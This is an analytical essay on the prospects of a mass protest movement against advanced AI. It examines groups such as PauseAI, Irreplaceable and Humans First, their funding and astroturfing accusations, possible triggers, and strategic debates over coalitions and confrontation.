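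The analysis in Waging Nonviolence listed five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It was pessimistic about the first two, since most people were more infatuated with chatbots than afraid of them and there had not yet been an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. The grievance has grown since then. But neither Coxon's warning nor the Hugging Face hack had the force of the video of George Floyd's killing, because Coxon only issued a warning and the hack left no injured people for television to show.

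Political conditions for a protest movement are mixed. In the autumn Trump said AI companies should "self-police", which gives campaigners a position to protest against but no ally in the White House. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a bill like Sanders and Casar's has a better chance of a hearing, though Trump could still veto it.

### Who could already be asked to march?

People who have protested before tend to have low thresholds for joining in, so other movements are the obvious place to recruit. Some members of Pull the Plug came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug had only about 300 members in the autumn, but its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people join the December march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) had already pointed the group's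 supporters to Pull the Plug and PauseAI. It also listed the Together Alliance, whose members claim to represent more than seven million people.

Yet the December march drew only hundreds of people, although *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) lists Extinction Rebellion as one of the march's organisers. An organisation can endorse a march with little effort, but to fill coaches, its local organisers have to persuade members to give up a Saturday for AI when they also care about rent, wages or the climate.

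The lack of protest in places without organisers suggests that even small groups matter. People in Croatia read the same news about rogue agents and Coxon, but srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* reports that nobody had organised a protest there by the autumn. The most visible sign of discontent came the year before, when hundreds of hobbyists complained about an AI-generated poster for a science-fiction convention. Croatia is a small country, so this is only weak evidence that organisers make the difference.

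AI could also become one grievance within a much larger protest movement. Berglund (2026), in *I study mass protests*, describes a wave of protests in many countries that year, including a Spanish general strike over housing that brought out millions. Berglund lists lost entry-level jobs and data centres among young people's grievances, and says that worsening job prospects were central to the protests in India. But a survey in six countries found that the protests were mainly about the cost of living. Protesters who blame AI for their poor job prospects may want jobs, cheaper homes or a tax on billionaires more than a pause in AI development.

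### Do mass movements grow slowly or start suddenly?

People worried about AI risk have argued online over whether small protests are worth holding. A sceptic who had joined protests against SOPA and against Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild a German railway station underground, recalled that the organisers had not held many small protests first. The sceptic guessed that a movement that goes many months without growing much is unlikely to start growing later. Starting early might do slight harm, because people could get used to dismissing the message.

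A defender of early organising replied that both protests drew on older movements. Southern Germany had a long history of environmental campaigns, and without it the station would probably not have caused mass protest. On this argument, PauseAI only needs to be ready when an incident makes people care, as German environmental groups were after Fukushima. It does not need to grow steadily into a mass movement. The sceptic agreed that such groundwork matters, but the two disagreed over whether small protests on the same issue are a useful part of it.

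Stuttgart 21 gives the defender some support. In 2007 opponents collected about 67,000 signatures for a referendum, which the city refused to hold. In autumn 2009 a handful of people began weekly Monday demonstrations. A year later, after police used water cannon against protesters in a park, tens of thousands marched. The small protests lasted about a year, much longer than the sceptic remembered but much shorter than PauseAI's three years so far.

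Fridays for Future, the school strike movement for the climate, grew even faster at first. Greta Thunberg, then 15, began striking alone outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018. Thousands of Australian pupils struck that November, and about 35,000 people marched in Brussels on one day in January. On 15 March 2019 more than a million people took part worldwide, by the organisers' count. Growing from one striker to a million in 207 days means doubling about every ten days, compared with seven months for PauseAI UK. By September the organisers counted about four million on a single day.

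According to Waging Nonviolence, the climate movement had spent decades building local groups and listening to increasingly desperate scientists before Greta Thunberg's protest in 2018. Students had also tried a strike before. On the first day of the Paris climate talks in 2015, about 50,000 students in more than 100 countries walked out, by the organisers' estimate, but nothing larger followed. The climate movement already existed then, so groundwork alone cannot explain why the same tactic took off three years later.

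Granovetter's model offers a partial explanation. A few absent classmates may be enough to persuade a pupil to strike, even without a crowd in the capital. The strike took place every Friday, so pupils who hesitated one week could join the next, whereas the 2015 strike happened only once. Missing an afternoon of school is also a much smaller sacrifice than losing a day's pay. These advantages do not explain why Thunberg attracted followers and other lone protesters did not, but the model would lead us to expect that kind of accident.

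AI campaigners have nothing comparable yet. Irreplaceable's October walkout also used schools and workplaces, but it lasted only one day. By the sceptic's test, PauseAI UK should continue because its crowds have grown, while the San Francisco marches, which peaked in July, are in more doubt. A weekly action that students could copy without permission would be an easy way to find out whether many more people would join.

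### Would it take mass unemployment?

Gabriel Weinberg expects concern about AI to lead to mass protest only if AI affects people's pay. Privacy, misinformation and environmental harm have made headlines for years without sustained protest or sweeping federal reform in the United States. Weinberg thinks job losses could be different because they would affect both parties' voters at once and every income group, "from cashiers to coders". They could also bring years of high unemployment, which would keep the protests going.

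Weinberg says this depends on the losses coming quickly and Washington doing little about them. Patience might run out soon. Weinberg notes that even among Republicans who expected tariffs to pay off, most would tolerate no more than a year of economic pain for them. But growth from AI might prevent a recession even as unemployment rose, and the government could then afford to support people from growing tax revenue before they protested.

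So far, workers fear job losses from AI more than they have experienced them. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But unemployment stood at 4.2% at the midterms, and the evidence on whether AI is already taking jobs from young people is mixed.

Like recent strikes over automation, job losses might also come too far apart to bring people together. Many people like using AI. In the CBS News poll, more workers expected it to make their own job easier than harder, though they tended to think it would reduce the number of jobs overall. These workers could support a pause, since it would let them keep the tools they have, but they may not feel angry enough to march for it.

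The claim that only job loss could cause mass protest is harder to defend. The school strikers of 2019 had lost no wages, and they kept going almost every week for more than a year. Most of the million people who filled Central Park in 1982 had lost no wages either. Weinberg's own favourite historical parallel is the 1911 fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York, which killed 146 garment workers and led to protests across party lines and swift labour reforms. But that was a sudden disaster with victims, which suggests that an accident could provoke as much protest as unemployment.

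### Four triggers and the protests they would cause

A protest's trigger affects its size, who turns up, how long they stay and what they want. Weinberg doesn't estimate the probability of mass protest, and the threshold model gives reason to distrust precise estimates. It is still possible to describe what each kind of protest would look like and what to watch for.

| Trigger | Likely form | Early signs |
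|---|---|---|
| **Fast job losses** | Union strikes and marches over pay and benefits, repeated for months | Unemployment rising among office staff in several industries at once; unions striking over AI in the same weeks |
| **An AI disaster with visible victims** | Large marches within weeks, mostly where groups already exist | Sign-ups that stay high a month later; first protests in countries that had none |
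| **Data centres** | Hundreds of local campaigns, with occasional marches on a state or national capital | Local groups sharing money and staff; opposition continuing after companies pay for power and water |
| **An election** | Canvassing, rallies and ballot measures more than street protest | Candidates promising a pause; more voters calling AI crucial |

Data-centre campaigns are the closest to becoming a mass movement. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and only 21% supported one. The Edinburgh march drew 6,000 people, more than any protest yet against frontier AI. These campaigns could produce a mass protest if local groups met on the same day in one capital, but most have little reason to, because each can win at home and has less reason to travel once it has stopped its own data centre. In Gallup's October poll, 30% of registered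 voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, so a party that took up the issue would find many voters who already care about it.

An AI disaster would probably bring out a crowd fastest, as Three Mile Island did within six weeks. The size of the response would depend on whether people blamed AI itself or one careless company, and on how quickly governments acted. If a government halted training the week after the disaster, campaigners might have little to march for, as in the Netherlands after Chernobyl, and they would have to decide whether a temporary halt was enough.

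Protest over job losses would take longer to build but could last for years. Unions already have members, money and a way to put pressure on employers, none of which PauseAI has on any scale. Unions would also write the demands, probably for income support, retraining and limits on dismissals. Campaigners for a pause could end up in the largest protest over AI in history without a pause being one of its demands.

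An election could strengthen the movement while shrinking its protests. Americans choose a president in November 2028, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. Activists who canvass for candidates will have less time for marches, and voters who trust a candidate to deal with AI may feel they have done their part. Small crowds in 2028 would therefore not necessarily mean the movement was weak. Volunteers, donations and candidates' promises would be better measures of its strength.

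More than one trigger could come at once. An accident during a campaign, or layoffs in towns already fighting a data centre, would bring together people who now protest separately. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups are an early sign of whether the movement is growing. If they fall back to about 50 after each scare, the scares are producing only temporary spikes. If each scare leaves the weekly figure higher than the last, more people are becoming willing to protest first. In Granovetter's model, a few more such people can raise the number who join from four to nearly everyone.

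## Who would lead a mass movement over AI?

A protest of tens of thousands of people needs someone to choose the day, the place and the demand. The campaigns founded to slow AI have never gathered more than about 1,000 people in one place. Large unions and a few politicians can gather far more, but they treat AI as one concern among many.

### Campaigns that began with AI

PauseAI thinks experts already make good arguments about AI but too few voters care. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians don't act because they face "no political constituency that cares about existential risk". At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, one MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes would drop the demand for a pause if somebody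 found a better way to prevent catastrophe, but they think a movement can only rally behind one clear demand.

PauseAI is a federation. Its branches in Britain, France and Germany are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money, and the international organisation pays to start new ones. It has spent less than $600,000 in three years and, in the summer of 2026, had enough money to last until October. PauseAI US is fully independent. For 2025, Elmore planned a protest every quarter, monthly leafleting and some lobbying, at a cost of nearly $300,000 a year, including $260,000 for salaries.

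Many of the British members had never campaigned before. One volunteer, Laiba Rehman, paused her astrophysics degree because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

Joseph Miller describes two hopes for the British branch in *One year of PauseAI UK*. In one, 10,000 volunteers lobby MPs as relentlessly as the sugar industry lobbies the US Congress. In the other, an AI disaster frightens millions of people, and a million of them march in Westminster. A commenter who admires Miller estimated the chance of the second by multiplying three rough guesses:

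0.5 (protests keep doubling) × 0.1 (a big enough scare) × 0.1 (the government acts) = 0.005, or 0.5%

The last guess may be too low, since a scare that brought out a million people would itself push the government to act. The commenter also noted that half of February's 300 marchers came with Pull the Plug, which leaves about 150 who came for a pause. The earlier turnouts were too uneven to show a steady doubling. But the smaller February figure also means that growth since then has been faster than it looked, because PauseAI UK drew between several hundred and 1,000 people on its own in November.

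Stop the AI Race depends heavily on its founder, Michaël Trazzi. Transformer described the crowd at its March protest as mostly men and nearly all white. The campaign wants supporters from both parties, and one organiser, Hunter Glenn, calls AI safety a bipartisan issue. Stop AI, the group that chained OpenAI's doors, has demanded that the company shut down, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

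Harry Atkinson, who used to edit film stories, set up Pull the Plug in late 2025 with Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how companies develop AI. Transformer notes that climate campaigners have long made similar demands with little success. Pull the Plug raises money through online crowdfunding.

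### Irreplaceable's plan for 2030

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of two climate groups, the Sunrise Movement and 350.org. It demands "a say", meaning that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI is used; "a stake", meaning that they share in the wealth it creates; and "a slowdown", which would prevent companies from developing AI that threatens humanity's survival. It uses the word "superintelligence" for this danger on its recruitment form but not on its home page.

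Someone worried only about layoffs can support the first two demands, a say and a stake, without any view on extinction. But Congress could grant those two and drop the slowdown, much as it kept the principle of a nuclear freeze while paying for new missiles.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a goal for each year:

- **2026:** Build a base by turning anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety into political power, with "millions of people" involved.
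- **2027:** Bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child-safety and climate organisations to agree on a federal agenda.
- **2028:** Press every politician who wants the movement's votes to endorse all three demands.
- **2029:** Push a new president and Congress to pass a law in their first hundred days, and send "hundreds of angry people" to the town halls of members who side with the industry.
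- **2030:** Have binding rules in force by 1 January.

The movement has drawn far fewer than millions of people in its first year. Organisers wanted walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October, but Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* put the number at just over 50.

The coalition planned for 2027 will be difficult to build, because its members want different things. Food & Water Watch, one of Irreplaceable's partners, opposes data centres, while the electricians' union opposes any moratorium on them. Local groups already use the campaign for their own causes. The students who walked out at Florida A&M in October belonged to a group called Dream Defenders, and WTXL found that they were mainly worried about AI surveillance.

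The last step has the tightest schedule. The new president takes office on 20 January 2029, so Congress and the regulators would have just over eleven months to pass a law and write the rules, with the industry lobbying against them throughout. The plan also has no fallback if the wrong candidates win in 2028. Even if it succeeded, it would be too late in the view of someone like Rehman, who expects the worst within two years.

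Humans in Control, one of Irreplaceable's partners, is also working towards the 2028 election but relies less on Congress. It is recruiting in states that vote early in the presidential primaries, when candidates are still settling their positions. It hopes that whoever wins will take executive action in early 2029 (Humans in Control, 2026). A president can act much faster than Congress, but the next president can reverse the action, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. The group's director, Jon Warnow, co-founded 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March.

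### Humans First and the populist right

In a 2025 Pew Research poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Humans First launched in March 2026 as a non-partisan group with a right-wing and a left-wing branch, but a month later it announced that it would organise only conservatives. Its new chair, Amy Kremer, said that left and right speak to their supporters in different ways. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Joe Allen, a writer close to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, had helped to start the group and quit over the split.

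Kremer organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009. She also helped to obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. Despite her history, Humans First has fairly mild demands. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the government vet the most powerful models before companies release them (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Under that proposal, companies could still train whatever they liked. Sources close to the administration said the group has no influence in the White House (Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026)).

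Humans First has since concentrated on data centres, but its crowds have been disappointing. It promised "huge" protests in July, but footage from five of them showed sparse attendance, according to a Fox News review quoted in Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026). At another protest, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Most of the marchers knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and the local organiser learned of Kremer's link to 6 January from a journalist that day.

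### Who can already fill a street?

Unions have the strongest claim to lead a mass protest. Waging Nonviolence (2026) calls them "perhaps the most important frontline of resistance to AI". In 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the East Coast struck over pay and automation. In March 2026 the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Bannon, Ralph Nader and two faith organisations. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the declaration's 34 principles include criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm.

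Signing a declaration doesn't commit a union to march, and unions that do march bring their own demands. When the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association joined the October rally in Boston, he called for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Churches have an advantage over AI groups because their members already meet every week. Some faith groups have signed the declaration, but asking their congregations to march would be a much bigger step.

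Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez drew more than 30,000 people each in Denver and Los Angeles, by the organisers' count, on a 2025 speaking tour against "oligarchy". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) places Sanders at the centre of progressive opposition to AI, with proposals for a data-centre moratorium, cooperation with China on safety and protection for workers. Indivisible helped to lead the 2025 "No Kings" protests against Trump, which drew millions by the organisers' count, but Irreplaceable does not list it as a partner.

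Organisers who have drawn huge crowds for one cause can't necessarily do so for another. The People's Climate March that Warnow helped to organise drew about 400,000 people in New York in 2014, and hundreds of thousands attended the Tea Party rallies of 2009. Neither Irreplaceable's climate veterans nor Kremer has drawn crowds close to that size over AI.

Parents and students have organised around narrower demands. In November 2026 an alliance of parent groups held rallies in seven cities against Google's AI tools in schools, according to Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026). About a week earlier, Google had announced that it would switch those tools off unless administrators turned them on. New York City had already imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils, though one parents' coalition wants two years.

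That month nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after the school made an AI-generated poster of a student. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) reports that the student and a classmate planned the walkout. It drew about eight times as many people as the national walkout had brought to OpenAI's office.

The grid places each candidate by its aims and tactics, as defined at the start.

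| | Conventional, lawful tactics | Confrontational or illegal tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited aims** | Humans First; most unions; churches; parents' groups | Pull the Plug |
| **Far-reaching aims** | PauseAI; PauseAI US; Stop the AI Race; Irreplaceable; Humans in Control; Sanders | Stop AI |

Pull the Plug is the hardest to classify as moderate or radical. It asks for regulation, a limited aim, but a binding citizens' assembly could vote to ban the technology altogether. Irreplaceable is lawful but harsher in tone than PauseAI, accusing AI companies of knowingly building "a doomsday machine".

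### Are these campaigns astroturf?

*Astroturfing* means presenting a campaign funded by wealthy interests as a spontaneous public one. Critics say that both Humans First and Irreplaceable do this, and both groups have links to the Center for AI Safety.

Two of the Center's staff incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the Center lent it money to start. Humans First had not repaid the loan by August, and Kremer would not say how large it was. By early 2024 the Center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. This grant-maker has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has also invested in Anthropic. Transformer, which reported these links, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

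Jeremy Ornstein, a former Sunrise organiser, was a strategist for Humans First when it was non-partisan and now works for both Irreplaceable and the Center, according to *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* in Protos, a cryptocurrency news site. Irreplaceable may therefore be the progressive half of Humans First under a new name, though this is an inference. Protos also reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to cover about a dozen campuses each, and that its privacy page lists two funds but no donors.

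Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the Center before she joined, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The unpaid loan weakens her claim of separation. Allen said he had "not been head-hunted and stooged", and the Center wrote that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better (NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report). Irreplaceable describes itself as "people-powered" and asks the public for donations. Protos published no reply from the group.

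Some of Humans First's accusers have interests of their own. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, called the group a front designed to sell regulation to conservatives. He is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council promotes Trump's plan to speed up data-centre construction. An employee of the consultancy Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated. Targeted Victory's chief executive helps lead the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future.

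The evidence shows that AI safety insiders started Humans First, and probably Irreplaceable too, but not that the protesters are fake. The Kenilworth marchers were already fighting a data centre near their homes and used Humans First for publicity. Greens would probably join any campaign against data centres, so the help of an Illinois Green Party chapter is weak evidence of the hidden left-wing control that Townhall sees in it.

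Paying organisers is also normal, since unions do it. Undisclosed donors are a better reason for suspicion, because supporters can't tell whether a donor chose the demands or could end the campaign by withdrawing funding. Under a published rule, Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. Irreplaceable and Humans First could answer much of the criticism by naming their donors.

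### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors also pay to shape public debate, and on a much larger scale. In American elections they mainly use *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with backing from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its aims was to counter warnings from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Fortune (2025).

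| Group | Position | Money | Named donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against tighter AI regulation | More than $75 million reported by spring 2026; $140 million by its own claim | Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale, Perplexity |
| Public First Action | For AI safety rules | $80 million by June 2026, by its own account | Anthropic ($20 million) |
| Guardrails Alliance | For AI safety rules | About $5 million, with at least $15 million more planned | Not stated |
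| PauseAI, excluding PauseAI US | For a pause | Under $600,000 in three years | Not stated |

The figures for Public First Action come from Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and those for Guardrails Alliance come from Blavity. Leading the Future's reported total is at least 125 times what PauseAI spent in three years.

AI companies are funding both sides of the fight over regulation. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Public First Action's largest known donor is itself building frontier models, so the group's money does little to help campaigners for a pause. Meta and Google also fund political committees in state races.

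The industry's defenders say that AI safety campaigners have rich backers too. For a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and some donors now pay online creators to reach the public. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, puts effective altruist spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes grants to left-of-centre causes and others, so it isn't comparable with a super PAC's budget. The side that spends more doesn't always win, either. In the data-centre votes, residents won almost everywhere despite being heavily outspent.

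### Staff, chapters, networks and famous faces

A campaign run by professional staff can start quickly. Irreplaceable, for example, organised a national walkout within two months of its launch. But staff need salaries, so the campaign depends on large donors and can be accused of astroturfing. The Pro-Human AI Coalition takes this model furthest. It unites more than 50 organisations on four continents and describes work on policy, messaging and markets, but doesn't mention marches.

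Humans in Control instead has paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams, in what it calls a "snowflake" model. If ten staff each trained five leaders, and each leader recruited a team of ten, the group would have 550 active volunteers (50 leaders and 500 team members) for ten salaries. This works only if volunteers stay and keep their teams going without close supervision, and the group says it is too early to know whether they will.

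A federation of chapters, like PauseAI, costs little to run, and it lasts longer because a branch can survive when the centre runs short of money. A common name and demand hold it together, but the demand also limits whom it can recruit. In a loose network, such as the local campaigns against data centres, nobody needs permission to act. According to the Miami Herald, Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, had never been politically active before they started a campaign to unseat three county officials who had backed a data centre near their home. But nobody can negotiate for such a network or call all its members to one city on the same day.

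A single public figure can lead a mass movement. Waging Nonviolence (2025) gives Martin Luther King and Greta Thunberg as examples, and says AI safety "has yet to find its lead vocalist". Hinton's warnings made headlines, but attention soon moved on. Coxon's resignation sent hundreds of people to PauseAI in a week, but that does not show that Coxon could lead them for years.

Sanders comes closest to being such a figure, but he turned 85 in September 2026, and he would put off many of the conservatives Kremer is trying to recruit. Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence bill, is younger and has been looking for common ground with libertarians on surveillance. Someone who isn't a politician could appeal to both parties more easily. Thunberg was unknown until she began her strike, so the eventual leader of a movement over AI may not yet belong to any of these groups.

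## Should leaders build a broad coalition, confront, or avoid mass politics?

Leaders of a movement over AI will have to decide how to treat companies, politicians and potential allies. Some people who fear advanced AI would rather have no movement at all and leave the work to experts and lobbyists.

### The case against building a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, argued against building a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Leicht argues that movements need fixed demands, because people join to win something specific and feel betrayed if their leaders change it. But useful policy on AI safety keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because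 everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can count a fall in the risk of extinction.

This argument works best against demands that contain a technical threshold. A law that limits the size of training runs, for example, could soon be out of date. PauseAI, by contrast, has asked for a pause since 2023 without having to change its slogan. A movement could keep a simple demand for years, but it would need experts to keep rewriting the bill.

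Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement. Most people who want AI regulated are worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, and far fewer are worried about extinction. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with other critics of AI would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. Nguyen gave the example of data centres' water use, on which the two sides struggle to agree.

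Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they listened to the ban's opponents because the opposition looked spontaneous. He argues that politicians respond to a small campaign because they take it as a sign of a much larger public mood, not because they want its 5,000 votes. If they learn that wealthy donors set the campaign up, they have less reason to believe that the wider public feels the same way.

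Critics accused Irreplaceable and Humans First of astroturfing, as Leicht had predicted, but they have made the same accusation against people who never organised a march. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* attacks groups lobbying in Tennessee and other Republican states because they are based in Washington and San Francisco. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of similar attacks on former employees and others who warn about AI, and argues that industry insiders helped spread them. Staying out of mass politics would therefore protect experts less than Leicht hopes.

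Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a direct interest in one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Artists could campaign over copyright in the same way, and workers over jobs. These groups would be hard to dismiss as fake. But they would have little reason to ask for limits on superintelligence, so somebody else would still have to make that case.

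### Would staying out make any difference?

Alex McCoy, who ran the left-wing branch of Humans First before the group dropped it, calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". McCoy told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the law, so the concerns of people worried about catastrophe will be left out if they don't take part. Leicht has since accepted much of this premise. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview with Schneider before the midterms, he predicted that members of the next Congress would feel they had to do something about AI.

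Whether safety campaigners could steer a movement once they had joined it remains in dispute. In the spring of 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, responded that a pause only in the United States would be worse than none, because money, researchers and computing power would move abroad, where American voters have no influence. Campaigners for a pause agree that it needs a treaty. But a treaty takes years, and politicians want something to show voters before the next election. Leicht expects them to pass the domestic ban and leave the treaty for later.

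*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Leicht's scenario requires safety campaigners to have enough power to make a pause popular but too little to influence its terms. It also predicts that American security officials would fight a unilateral pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that officials strong enough to delay a popular law for years would probably be strong enough to kill it. He also thinks the range of outcomes he fears is wide, because adding a treaty to a popular domestic ban would be a precise and difficult change.

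The text of the data-centre bill gives Leicht's critics some support. It would ban exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect workers and the environment and guard humanity against existential risks. Somebody concerned about extinction evidently influenced the drafting. But the bill had little chance of passing, so its sponsors had not yet had to make concessions. Leicht adds that other countries already have many chips and could eventually make more.

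### One demand or several?

A campaign can have a narrow demand and very varied members. Lovely (2026) points out in *Freeze AI!* that the nuclear freeze brought together retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, trade unions and Catholic bishops. They disagreed about much else, but they only had to agree on a one-sentence demand. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says the group similarly welcomes people with any kind of worry about AI, provided they support its solutions.

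A single demand has to attract people by itself, which is a weakness. Transformer reports that extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll. McCoy therefore wants protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these "symptoms" of the enormous power that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering. On this view, people who fear superintelligence and people who fear losing their jobs have the same opponents.

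Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug says that present harms and future dangers do not have to compete. That is true on a march, where people can protest both, but the two do compete in a bill. Suppose a coalition asks for worker protection, child safety, limits on surveillance, cheaper electricity and a pause. Companies will fight hardest against the pause because it would cost them most, and the other four demands have larger constituencies. If Congress offers those four without the pause, most of the coalition will be tempted to accept, and the members who care most about extinction will be too few to stop them.

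A coalition can try to prevent this by agreeing beforehand that nobody settles alone. Irreplaceable's plan to make politicians endorse all three of its demands is a version of that rule. But only the loyalty of coalition members enforces it, and a union that turned down a good law on workplace surveillance to save a pause that another group wanted would have to justify that to its own members. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, is already asking Congress for separate laws, and has issued a statement praising bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour-market data.

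The choice therefore depends on what a leader wants to win. Combining demands is better for gathering a large crowd and passing some kind of AI law. Demanding only a pause may never attract enough people to pass a law, but it is the better way to make sure that a law includes a pause. Leaders could use both approaches by keeping a separate organisation for the pause within a wider alliance, so that at least one group in the negotiations has no other demand to settle for.

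### What happens if one party adopts the cause

De Simone says that American climate campaigners let their issue become partisan and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". The makeup of the new Congress supports his view. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans, and then President Trump's signature.

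AI is not yet a partisan issue among voters. Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming* cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The poll also found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI. The organisations are more divided along party lines. Humans First recruits only conservatives, and Irreplaceable's partners for the October walkout included the Sunrise Movement and Blue Future but no conservative group.

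The declaration that united Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck with teachers and actors was an attempt to avoid this division. But Leicht doubts that an alliance of the populist left and right can pass laws. Moderates decide close votes, and a proposal that both Sanders and Bannon like may put them off. Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have agreed before, for instance on capping credit-card interest, with little result. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data-centre bill within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First".

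The same alliance did help to defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025. Leicht's explanation is that people can easily unite to block something for different reasons, but must agree on details to write a law. There are now signs of a middle ground. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Its members want to reduce AI's dangers without losing America's lead, so they might support audits but not a pause.

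Protest movements can also shrink when a friendly party takes power. In *Party in the Street* (2015), the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas studied the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, largely by surveying demonstrators. Its marches were enormous under George W. Bush, shrank after the Democrats won Congress in 2006, and collapsed after Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008, although both wars continued and Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas found that many Democrats had been marching against a Republican president as much as against war, and stopped once their party won. The financial crisis and Obama's promise to leave Iraq may also have drawn people away.

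AI protesters may behave differently because they are angry at companies, and elections do not change who runs them. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 will be a poor test of this while Trump is still president. A Democratic win in 2028 would be a much better one, but it would come just as Irreplaceable needs crowds to push its law through Congress. If Heaney and Rojas's finding applies to AI, many of Irreplaceable's supporters would stop turning up then. A leader could reduce this risk by recruiting people who do not identify with either party and by asking candidates for promises with deadlines.

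### The case for confrontation

People who favour confrontation argue that modest requests gain nothing because opponents resist them as fiercely as bold ones. California's governor vetoed even the light-touch SB 1047. A Republican state legislator's bill covered only developers of the very largest models and capped penalties at $1 million, yet the White House treated it as "existential" (The Next Web, 2026). By then Trump had created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

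In these cases, moderating a demand did not stop the industry from opposing it. That does not mean a bolder demand would do better, because a bolder bill needs the same votes and gives wavering legislators more reasons to refuse. But if opponents fight equally hard either way, campaigners lose less than they might expect by asking for more.

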